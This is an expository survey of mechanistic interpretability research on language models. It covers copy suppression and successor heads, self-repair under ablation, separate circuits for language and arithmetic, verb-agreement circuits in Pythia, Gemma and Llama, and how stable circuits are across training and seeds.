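D_removed is the average change in the model's predictions, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its mean. D_kept is the average change when only the copy suppression part of that contribution is kept. Keeping copy suppression alone prevents more than three-quarters of the change, and 88.1 per cent of it in the 1 per cent of cases where the head matters most.

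The description still leaves out when the head acts strongly or weakly, but it accounts for behaviour that had looked like separate jobs. When a string of random tokens repeats, head 10.7 lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition, just as it lowers the score of "Mary" on IOI sentences. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and, with weaker effects, in Pythia.

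### A head with several jobs

When a successor head attends to an item in a familiar sequence, such as "Monday", it raises the score of the next item, "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They passed each item through the model's first MLP, the head's output-value matrix and the matrix that produces the logits, then checked whether the next item scored higher than any other in the same sequence. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the items. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

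The researchers looked most closely at head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP's output, they found features that numbers with the same last digit tend to share. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "February" and "second". Changing these features affects the head's output. When the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth", which comes after "seventh".

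When the new digit was larger than the old one, edits like this worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head also has a general bias towards later items, which these features don't explain. The edits didn't work for days of the week or letters.

On ordinary text, the head did more than pick the next item in a sequence. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages from the Pile and found the places where the head's direct contribution improved the next prediction. Picking the next item accounted for 38.2 per cent of the total improvement. About a third came from completing acronyms, copying earlier words and picking an item further along in the sequence. The remaining 28.7 per cent fitted none of these descriptions.

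That isn't directly comparable with the 76.9 per cent for head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues deleted everything except the proposed mechanism and measured how much of the head's effect remained. Gould and colleagues instead sorted predictions into categories by fairly loose rules. For example, they counted a case as copying if the right word was among the five tokens the head attended to most, even if the head had helped for some other reason.

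A researcher who had tested the successor head only on days and months would have called it a counting head and missed more than half of its contribution. Counting and acronyms, its two main jobs, have no obvious common rule, unlike repeated random tokens and repeated names. Someone may still find a more general description that covers both jobs.

### When other parts make up for a loss

Removing a head (ablation) may not worsen the model's answers on a second task even if the head matters there, because other parts may compensate, as they do in GPT-2 small when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether this self-repair also happens on ordinary text when only one head is removed.

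They began with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without going through any later part. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing the head's output removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 because the rest of the model adds back 0.3.

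Rushing and Nanda ran this test on a million tokens with Pythia-1B and repeated it on models of other sizes and families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes later parts overcompensated and the correct token's logit went up. In Pythia-410M, head 20.14 often had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect hardly predicted how much the logit would change if the head were removed.

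Part of the compensation doesn't come from other heads or neurons at all. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, layer normalisation divides it by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

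In an invented example, a logit is 10, a head's direct effect drops from 0.5 to 0, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may explain about 30 per cent of self-repair.

The choice of ablation matters here too. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, consider the tokens where it normally helps most. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text shrank the divisor on 90.7 per cent of these tokens. Using its average output shrank the divisor on 98.8 per cent, and using zero shrank it on all of them.

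Some neurons contribute in a different way. They normally cancel some of what earlier parts write, and they cancel less when an earlier part is switched off. This resembles copy suppression, but most of the effect comes from a small set of neurons that changes from prompt to prompt. It is unclear why training produces self-repair. One speculative idea is that each layer refines the prediction it receives, so later layers correct some of the damage.

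A claim such as "this head copies names" is difficult to prove by ablation. If removing a head changes nothing, the head may be idle, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss. The amount of compensation varies between prompts, so a head that does the same work on two tasks can seem important on one and useless on the other. Freezing the later parts at their normal values, including the LayerNorm divisor, avoids this problem, but it measures only the head's direct effect, not what the model would do without the head.

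### Language and arithmetic

Even if individual heads have several jobs, a model could still use separate parts for broad abilities such as language and arithmetic. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested this on five newer models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The question comes from neuroscience, where some patients with severely impaired grammar can still do arithmetic.

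The study used ten tasks, with 500 pairs of prompts for each. Some were arithmetic problems such as 2 * 1 + 3, written in figures or in words. Others tested language alone, such as choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", or completing "roses, and other" with "flower". A third group used arithmetic expressions but required no calculation. In one, the model only had to spell out an expression in words.

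Patching every connection in models of this size would take too long, so they estimated each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change:

score = (sender's clean output − sender's corrupted output) · average gradient at the receiver

They kept the top 2.5 per cent of connections as the circuit for each task. Then they ran one task using the circuit found for another, patching every connection outside that circuit from the corrupted prompt. In the results for Qwen3-8B below, a score of 0 means performance no better than on the corrupted prompt, and 1 means performance as good as the whole model's.

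| Circuit found for | Sums in figures | Sums in words | Spelling out | "Is" or "are" | "He" or "she" | "Flower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in figures | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
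| "Flower" | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The two circuits for sums are nearly interchangeable, even though one task uses numerals and the other uses words, but they are almost useless for the three language tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic rely on largely separate circuits. The overlap in connections supports this conclusion, since it was low in general but relatively high between the two kinds of sum.

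The separation is less clean when the language circuits are tested on sums. All three recover about a quarter of the model's performance, and the circuit for sums itself recovers only 60 per cent. The language circuits don't transfer well to one another either. The "flower" circuit scores 0.07 on "is" or "are", barely above the arithmetic circuits, so some of the apparent boundary between language and arithmetic in Qwen3-8B may just be a difference between any two tasks. The boundary is clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the "he" or "she" circuit scores 0.94 on verbs and the circuit for sums in figures scores 0.25.

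The spelling-out circuit also does surprisingly well on sums, at 0.48, though spelling out requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a circuit fixed at 2.5 per cent includes connections that spelling out doesn't need. They repeated the test using, for each task, the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on that task. The spelling-out circuits then transferred less well to other tasks, and the gap between language and arithmetic remained.

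They also compared the circuits for two tasks that require grouping. In one, the model had to identify the part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and in the other, the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. If language and arithmetic shared a mechanism for nested structure, each circuit should also have worked on the other task. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.57 on arithmetic but 0.14 on sentences, and the sentence circuit scored 0.69 on sentences but 0.18 on arithmetic. The models may not group arithmetic expressions step by step at all, in which case arithmetic would have no such mechanism to share with language.

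## How do pretrained models make a verb agree with its subject?

Pythia-1B makes a verb agree with its subject in three steps. Neurons at the subject register whether it is plural, an attention head moves that information to the last word before the verb, and neurons there raise the score of the matching verb form. Yao and colleagues described this circuit in 2026. Earlier researchers had looked for agreement in attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, and their results help show which parts of a model work well as the units of a circuit.

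Linguists have used agreement to test language models for about a decade, because the rule is easy to state but hard to imitate by looking at nearby words. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, and some of them may be nouns that would take a different verb form. After "The key to the cabinets", a program that used only which words tend to follow one another would choose "are". Choosing "is" requires identifying "key" as the subject. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John only has to compare two names, but agreement applies to every noun, so it tests whether a model has a general grammatical category such as "plural".

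Researchers were looking for the mechanism before GPT-2 existed. Yao and colleagues trace the search to 2018, when researchers identified parts of recurrent networks that handle agreement. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes one word at a time.

### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) looked for a circuit made only of attention heads. The simplest prompts were a single name, such as "Alice", after which the model had to prefer "walks" to "walk". Africa ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by path patching, added them to the circuit one at a time, and used resample ablation on the rest. A circuit of 12 heads chose the right form 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the whole model.

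Harder prompts required many more heads. For subjects like "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the whole model. On prompts that combined plurals, negation, pronouns, past tense and irregular verbs, the circuit grew to 125 heads and was right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model.

These results are weak evidence about agreement. Guessing between two forms would be right half the time, so 53 per cent is barely better than chance. Africa doubts conclusions drawn from the poorer scores, because a search that judges one head at a time can miss heads that only work together. In the simplest prompts, "Alice" is both the subject and the last word, so no head has to move its number to another position. Some other prompts tested the choice between "walked" and "walk", which differ in tense. GPT-2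 small may spread agreement over most of its heads, but the search may also have failed, or the important computation may happen in the MLPs, which the circuit didn't separate into parts.

### Features instead of heads

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from much smaller parts, the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained these autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, and failed to reconstruct between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept the error vectors as nodes that a circuit could include, so that splitting the activations into features did not change the model's computation.

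Patching so many features one by one would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used the gradient shortcut that Kisako and colleagues later applied to connections. It multiplies the change in a feature between the two sentences by the slope of the verb preference with respect to that feature. This works well only if the relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose that raising a feature from 0 to 1 flips the verb and raising it further does nothing. If the feature's value in the original sentence is 2, the slope there is zero and the estimate misses the feature. The researchers therefore averaged the slope at ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. They kept the features and connections whose estimated effects passed a threshold.

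They applied this method to four kinds of sentence:

- "The parents", with nothing between subject and verb
- "The athlete that the managers", where the missing verb belongs to "managers"
- "The athlete that the managers like", where the missing verb belongs to "athlete"
- "The secretaries near the cars"

Circuits made of features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating a few nodes in the feature circuits removed the model's preference for the right verb, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. People who rated samples of both found the features much easier to interpret.

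The node counts make the features look somewhat better than they are, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a single feature or neuron. The circuits did much worse without the error nodes from the residual stream. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because parts in the first layers respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

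To see how the features work together, Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect the subject's number and raise the scores of matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of a relative clause or a prepositional phrase ("that the managers like" or "near the cars") and help move the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuits for these two constructions overlap substantially, so Pythia-70M seems to handle them similarly despite their different grammar. But the 86-node circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, which leaves most of the model's performance unexplained. According to Yao and colleagues, the same line of work produced an agreement circuit of fewer than 250 nodes in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

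### Editing a model through its features

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by recognising gender alone.

The circuit for its decisions had 67 features. The researchers read text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women, and ablated them. This technique, which they call SHIFT, does not use labelled examples of female professors or male nurses, which most other remedies need. In the results below, "gender" is how often the answer matched the person's gender (50 per cent would be chance), and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination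 of gender and job.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced examples | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced examples. The researchers tried to do the same with neurons but gave up, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced examples to choose 55 neurons for ablation, accuracy on professions reached only 75.5 per cent.

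Feature circuits can also separate the mechanisms behind what looks like one behaviour. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped contexts from ordinary text and found circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the model continued a numbered series such as "A3 … A" with "4". Some features detected the repeated "A" and copied the "3", and another raised the score of the next number. This resembles an induction head and a successor head working together.

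### Neurons reconsidered

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that neurons did badly in such comparisons because researchers had measured them in the wrong place. Marks and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in the vectors that parts of the model write to the residual stream. Every neuron in an MLP can contribute to every number in the MLP's output. The 2026 paper instead used the activations of the MLP neurons before the MLP combines them into its output.

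In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits for the same four kinds of sentence about 100 times smaller. The paper suggests this is because an MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages training to give single neurons distinct roles. Nothing similar encourages distinct roles for the individual numbers in the MLP's output.

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits, so the researchers also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. RelP computes slopes in a simplified version of the model that treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a fixed number. Llama's neurons, for example, use a function that multiplies an input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. When x is 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the result is 1.76. A small change in x also changes σ(x), which makes the true slope 1.09, but RelP holds σ(x) at 0.88 and uses that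 as the slope. It freezes the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation in the same way. A neuron's score is then

score = slope in the simplified model · (activation on the original sentence − activation on its partner)

The researchers used the simplified model only to rank neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the real model. Circuits of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits of autoencoder features. RelP also takes less compute than their version of integrated gradients, because it needs one backward pass instead of ten.

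The comparison depends on the autoencoders, which the researchers took from a public collection for Llama. Better ones might produce smaller circuits. The researchers did not return to Pythia-70M to correct the earlier figure of 1,500, although they report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models. One clear advantage of using neurons is that they are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error to account for.

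A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Some neurons have recognisable roles. When the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP gives high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in the group for naming a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

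### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-1B and also searched for the head that carries the subject's number. Their main sentences, such as "The guard near the doctors", combine 16 nouns for people with six prepositions. The model chooses between "is" and "are", "was" and "were", or "has" and "have". The researchers used 400 pairs of sentences to look for the circuit and 192 others to test it. Pythia-1B got both sentences right in 94.8 per cent of pairs.

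Their circuit contains 18 neurons and head 13.7 (L13 H7 in the paper). Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, act at the subject and detect plurals. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. The circuit therefore marks only plural subjects.

Head 13.7 moves this information to the last word before the verb. On its own it has a necessity of 67 per cent and a sufficiency of 68 per cent. The head's output begins as a list of 256 numbers, but the subject's number takes up a single direction in it. To find this direction, Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping the activation along it, and nothing else, has the largest possible effect on the verb. If v is that direction (with length 1), x is the head's activation and x̄ is its average, they ablated only the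 information along v by calculating

x′ = x + (v · x̄ − v · x)v

Ablating only the direction v gave a necessity of 71 per cent, slightly more than ablating the whole head. The researchers also ran the opposite test, ablating the other 255 dimensions and leaving v intact, and the preference for the right verb became slightly stronger. This second test is at least as informative as the first, because a method that searches for an effective direction will often find one.

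The last eight neurons act at the word before the verb, in layers 14 and 15. Three favour the verb form that matches the subject. One is active after plural subjects and raises "are", "were" and "have", while the other two are active after singular subjects and raise the singular forms. The remaining five favour the wrong form, and ablating them all increases the model's preference for the right verb by 24.7 per cent, so they resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Yao and colleagues don't explain what these neurons are for.

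Mean-ablating the 18 neurons and the head lowers the average preference for the right verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. Replacing their activations with those from the partner sentence reverses the preference to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 per cent. When the researchers ran the same tests on head 13.7 together with every neuron in those layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, the scores rose only to 83 and 88 per cent.

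### Choices made by hand

Yao and colleagues assembled this circuit by hand, starting with high-scoring neurons from RelP. They added a few neurons that write along the directions for grammatical number they had found with distributed alignment search, which brought the total to 21 candidates. They then removed three that made little difference to the scores. They wanted to keep strong neurons that push towards the wrong verb, because those are part of how the model works. They do not claim that the result is the smallest or best possible circuit.

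The researchers also chose to leave out the first MLP, because ablating it at the subject damages the model's predictions too broadly to measure agreement. They suspect that this MLP creates the plural signal and that the circuit only passes it on. The circuit also omits head 15.2, which carries some information about number, and the neurons at the preposition. Omitting those neurons matters because head 13.7 collects the subject's number partly from the preposition, and its link to the preposition has about half the effect of its link to the subject.

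Several checks suggest that the choice of neurons was not arbitrary. All 18 rank in the top 35 under two versions of RelP and under integrated gradients. The researchers also replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with activations from random sentences. The preference for the right verb stayed close to its normal 3.48, at 3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same number as the original and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. These other neurons therefore contribute little information about number, though parts elsewhere in the model may contribute more.

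### Where the circuit works and where it fails

The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on others:

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause about someone else's action | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
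| Nothing in between | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia (the WikiText collection) | "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

The results hold up well on new sentences. The circuit's sufficiency was 82 per cent with 13 new subject nouns and 85 per cent with 36 new pairs of verbs. Adding an adjective or an opening phrase such as "At the office" made little difference.

Most of the 80 sentences in the Wikipedia test have a prepositional phrase straight after the subject, as in "The origins of Imagism" or "The budget of the film". They show that the circuit works with real vocabulary and longer phrases, but in a construction much like the original one. The relative clauses change the grammar more, but the noun inside them is always singular, so it can mislead the model only when the subject is plural.

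When an adverb is added, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency falls to 42 per cent. Replacing its activations with those from the partner sentence leaves a preference of 0.56 for the original verb, so the swap no longer changes the answer on average. The full model still prefers the right verb, slightly more strongly than before, so other parts of it must contribute much of that preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons before the verb may only contribute immediately after a noun phrase, and that the model uses different ones after an adverb. Testing that would mean keeping the rest of the circuit and searching for new neurons at the adverb.

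### How the circuit formed

Pythia-1B learned agreement early, but the way it computed agreement kept changing. At steps 256 and 512 it favoured singular verbs for every subject. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, it got 99.0 per cent of the pairs right. It was slightly less accurate at the end of training, when its mistakes came from sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject, a kind of error linguists call agreement attraction.

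For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject and counted how many they needed for a necessity and a sufficiency of at least 50 per cent. They also scored each head by its necessity or its sufficiency, whichever was lower:

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
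| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the drop in the number of important neurons came before step 18,000, while accuracy hardly changed. The counts are estimates, because the researchers tested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and filled in the values between them, so the later rise to 41 may be partly noise. The important neurons mostly stayed the same, with 20 of the 21 at step 18,000 also among the 41 at step 50,000.

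During training, those neurons came to affect the verb through a different head. Early on, blocking head 15.7 removed much of their effect, but by the end, blocking head 13.7 did so instead. Layer 15 is the last layer in Pythia-1B, and its heads and MLP run in parallel, so no neuron can use the output of head 15.7. Head 13.7 is two layers earlier, so its output can reach neurons in layers 14 and 15, where all eight of the circuit's final neurons are.

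Yao and colleagues propose an untested explanation for why the circuit shrinks and the heads change. They suggest that the early circuit forms by chance from whatever features are useful, and that a smaller, more specialised one then develops from it.

### Ten runs of Pythia-410M

The researchers repeated this analysis on ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. All ten had learned agreement by step 2,000, with accuracies between 88.5 and 100 per cent. Two of the runs are the outliers whose loss spiked during training. In each of the other eight, the number of subject neurons fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. In two of these, the number dropped to 23 and 24 before rising again.

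In all ten runs, agreement depended on a few heads in the later layers. At the end of training, the most important head was in layer 16 in two runs and in layer 23, the last, in another. Its score ranged from 32.4 to 87.6 per cent across runs. In six runs, the most important head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. The new head was in an earlier layer in three of them, as in Pythia-1B, in a later layer in two and in the same layer in one. Other runs of Pythia-1B might therefore not show a shift to an earlier layer.

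In the two outlier runs, the circuits changed abruptly when the loss spiked. The spike did not harm one run's ability to make verbs agree, but that run needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. The other run lost much of this ability and relearned it. It needed 35 neurons before the spike and 255 at the end, with only one in common. A model can therefore keep or recover the same behaviour with almost entirely different neurons.

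### English and Spanish in Gemma

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B. Its English sentences contain a relative clause and come from CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks that Yao and colleagues also took templates from. Ferrando and Costa-jussà wrote Spanish sentences in the same style, using nouns and verbs generated by GPT-4.

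Head 13.7 has the largest effect in both languages. It coincidentally has the same label as the head in Pythia-1B. The main direction of variation in its output separates singular subjects from plural ones. Neurons in the following MLPs respond to this direction, and one in layer 13 has the largest effect. Because neurons in Gemma can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, this neuron makes plural verbs more likely when it is positive and singular verbs more likely when it is negative. The circuit in Pythia-1B uses separate neurons for singular and plural verbs.

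To test whether the two languages share the signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction in English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α · English number direction

The size of the change, α, came from a separate set of sentences. Adding the direction made the model choose plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. This is stronger evidence than finding that the model uses the same head in both languages, because a head could carry unrelated signals in each.

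The researchers found a head with a similar role in Gemma 7B and another in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects. These results and those from Pythia-1B suggest that training often produces one main head that carries number in one direction. But the Gemma models come from one developer, and English and Spanish are related languages that both mark number on verbs.

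### Twenty-nine languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 languages in models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In 24 of the languages, present-tense verbs change with the subject, while in four, including Chinese, they don't in the cases tested. English is in between, since a regular verb adds "-s" only after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun.

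Every prompt followed the same template, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", translated into each language. The researchers patched each attention head from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another and measured how much of the preference for the right ending this restored, calculating the score in the same way as sufficiency. This produced a map of the important heads for each language in each model. They correlated the maps only within a model, because heads with the same label in different models don't correspond to each other.

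Languages that conjugate their verbs had similar maps, even when they were not closely related. To include languages without conjugation, which have no wrong ending to compare, the researchers also measured the change in the right form's score alone. On that measure, two conjugating languages were much more alike than a conjugating language and a non-conjugating one. English was more like the conjugating languages in prompts that needed the "-s" ending than in those that didn't. Because both sets of prompts were in English, the need to mark agreement explains the difference better than a general peculiarity of the language does.

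The maps show where the important heads are, but not whether those heads have the same effect in each language. The main comparison ignores whether a head helps or hinders the right answer, so a head that makes the right ending more likely in Spanish and less likely in another language would count as a match. Gidi and colleagues therefore also checked where the shared heads attend. They divided each head's attention between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else, and report an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages. But each profile has only three numbers, and "everything else" is usually the largest by far. Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would mean the same proportions), so high similarity is weak evidence that the heads do the same thing.

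The study also used only prompts that the models answered correctly and did not examine the MLPs. A request to conjugate a verb is unlike ordinary writing, and its pronoun is right next to the verb, so the results don't show whether the same heads would identify the subject of a long German or Turkish sentence when other nouns separate it from the verb.

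## Does a circuit survive more training, a new random seed or a larger model?

The individual heads in a circuit often change as training continues, but the kinds of head last longer. Models with different seeds can have the same kind of head in different layers. Heads that copy names form at about the same point in training in Pythia models of very different sizes, and when one of them stops copying names, the model still gets the names right.

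In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints saved during training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They measured only the performance of the two larger models, because finding circuits in those would have taken too much computing time.

They used four tasks:

- choosing "Mary" over "John" (the IOI task), with 70 sentences
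- completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, with 200 sentences
- choosing "are" over "is" after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet", with 200 sentences
- choosing "he" over "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", with 70 sentences

Each sentence had a corrupted partner that pushed the model towards other answers. In the partner of the IOI sentence, for example, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". At each checkpoint, the researchers used gradients to estimate how important each connection between heads and MLPs was. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carried values from the corrupted partner. The search covered circuits of up to 5 per cent of the model's connections.

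Under the 80 per cent rule, every circuit must meet the same minimum faithfulness. The rule doesn't test completeness, because Tigges and colleagues considered the existing test too complicated and too demanding computationally. Some apparent changes in a circuit may also come from the search itself. If two heads matter about equally and the circuit needs only one of them to reach 80 per cent, a small change in their scores can change which one is included, even though the model works much as before.

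### When the heads form

By the end of training, all the models except the smallest did about equally well on each task. Larger models did not always learn faster. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as Pythia-160M.

To see whether particular heads explain this timing, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit with tests from earlier studies. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, and the models' ability to choose a later year emerged immediately afterwards. Successor heads formed at around the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Copy suppression heads formed in the same period, but how quickly and strongly they formed varied between models.

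Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the new abilities, and that a limit on how early the heads can form may explain why very large models don't learn faster. Their evidence is mostly about timing, though, and they did not stop a head from forming to see whether the ability still appeared. The link is also weaker later in training, when successor heads weaken but performance on years doesn't fall. The researchers suggest that fewer heads may then be performing the task, each with a larger effect.

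They also suggest a reason for the shared schedule. If a model learns the most frequently useful skills first, models of all sizes should learn the same skills at similar times when trained on the same text.

### Heads that change jobs

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to behave more like a successor head. The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout.

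Head 5.9's behaviour weakened as head 11.0's grew. Head 11.0 may have taken over from 5.9, but the scores alone don't establish that. Ablating 11.0 before and after the change would test whether the model had come to depend on it. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady, but leave the mechanism to later work.

They also compared the full list of parts in each circuit across checkpoints, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

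J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 20 parts each, with 15 in common, would score 0.6, because they share 15 of 25 distinct parts. Circuits in the larger models were generally more stable from one checkpoint to the next, while those in the models with 70 and 160 million weights changed more abruptly. The circuits for choosing a pronoun could change considerably even late in training. Circuits generally grew more similar to the final one over time, but parts kept entering and leaving.

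### Same parts or same algorithm?

A model could change its heads and still solve the task in the same way, much as a relay team can replace a runner. Tigges and colleagues tested this for IOI. They worked out the circuit in the finished Pythia-160M, then used path patching to calculate a score for each of its three steps:

score = effect of the expected kinds of head / effect of all heads that could act at that step

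| Step | Expected kinds of head |
|---|---|
| Changing the scores of the two names | Name movers and copy suppression heads |
| Telling the name movers where to attend | S-inhibition heads |
| Informing the S-inhibition heads | Induction heads and duplicate token heads |

The test covered models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, starting once all the kinds of head were present. The first score stayed above 70 per cent, and the other two were generally above 50 per cent. None of the three scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

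The circuit in Pythia differs slightly from the one in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads work against the right answer, "Mary", in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the repeated name, "John". The mechanism can still be the same, because in Pythia both names are strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the one that appears more often. Pythia therefore rules out the repeated name both by lowering its score directly and by steering the name movers away from it. The circuits in larger Pythia models also have duplicate token heads, which the circuit in Pythia-160M lacks.

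The steady scores are weaker evidence for a single algorithm than they appear, because the researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint using low thresholds. A head needed to score only 10 per cent on the relevant test to count as a name mover or a copy suppression head, and at the third step it needed only an above-average induction or duplicate token score. For the first step, the paper's main text includes only heads that help the right answer, but its appendix also lists negative name movers.

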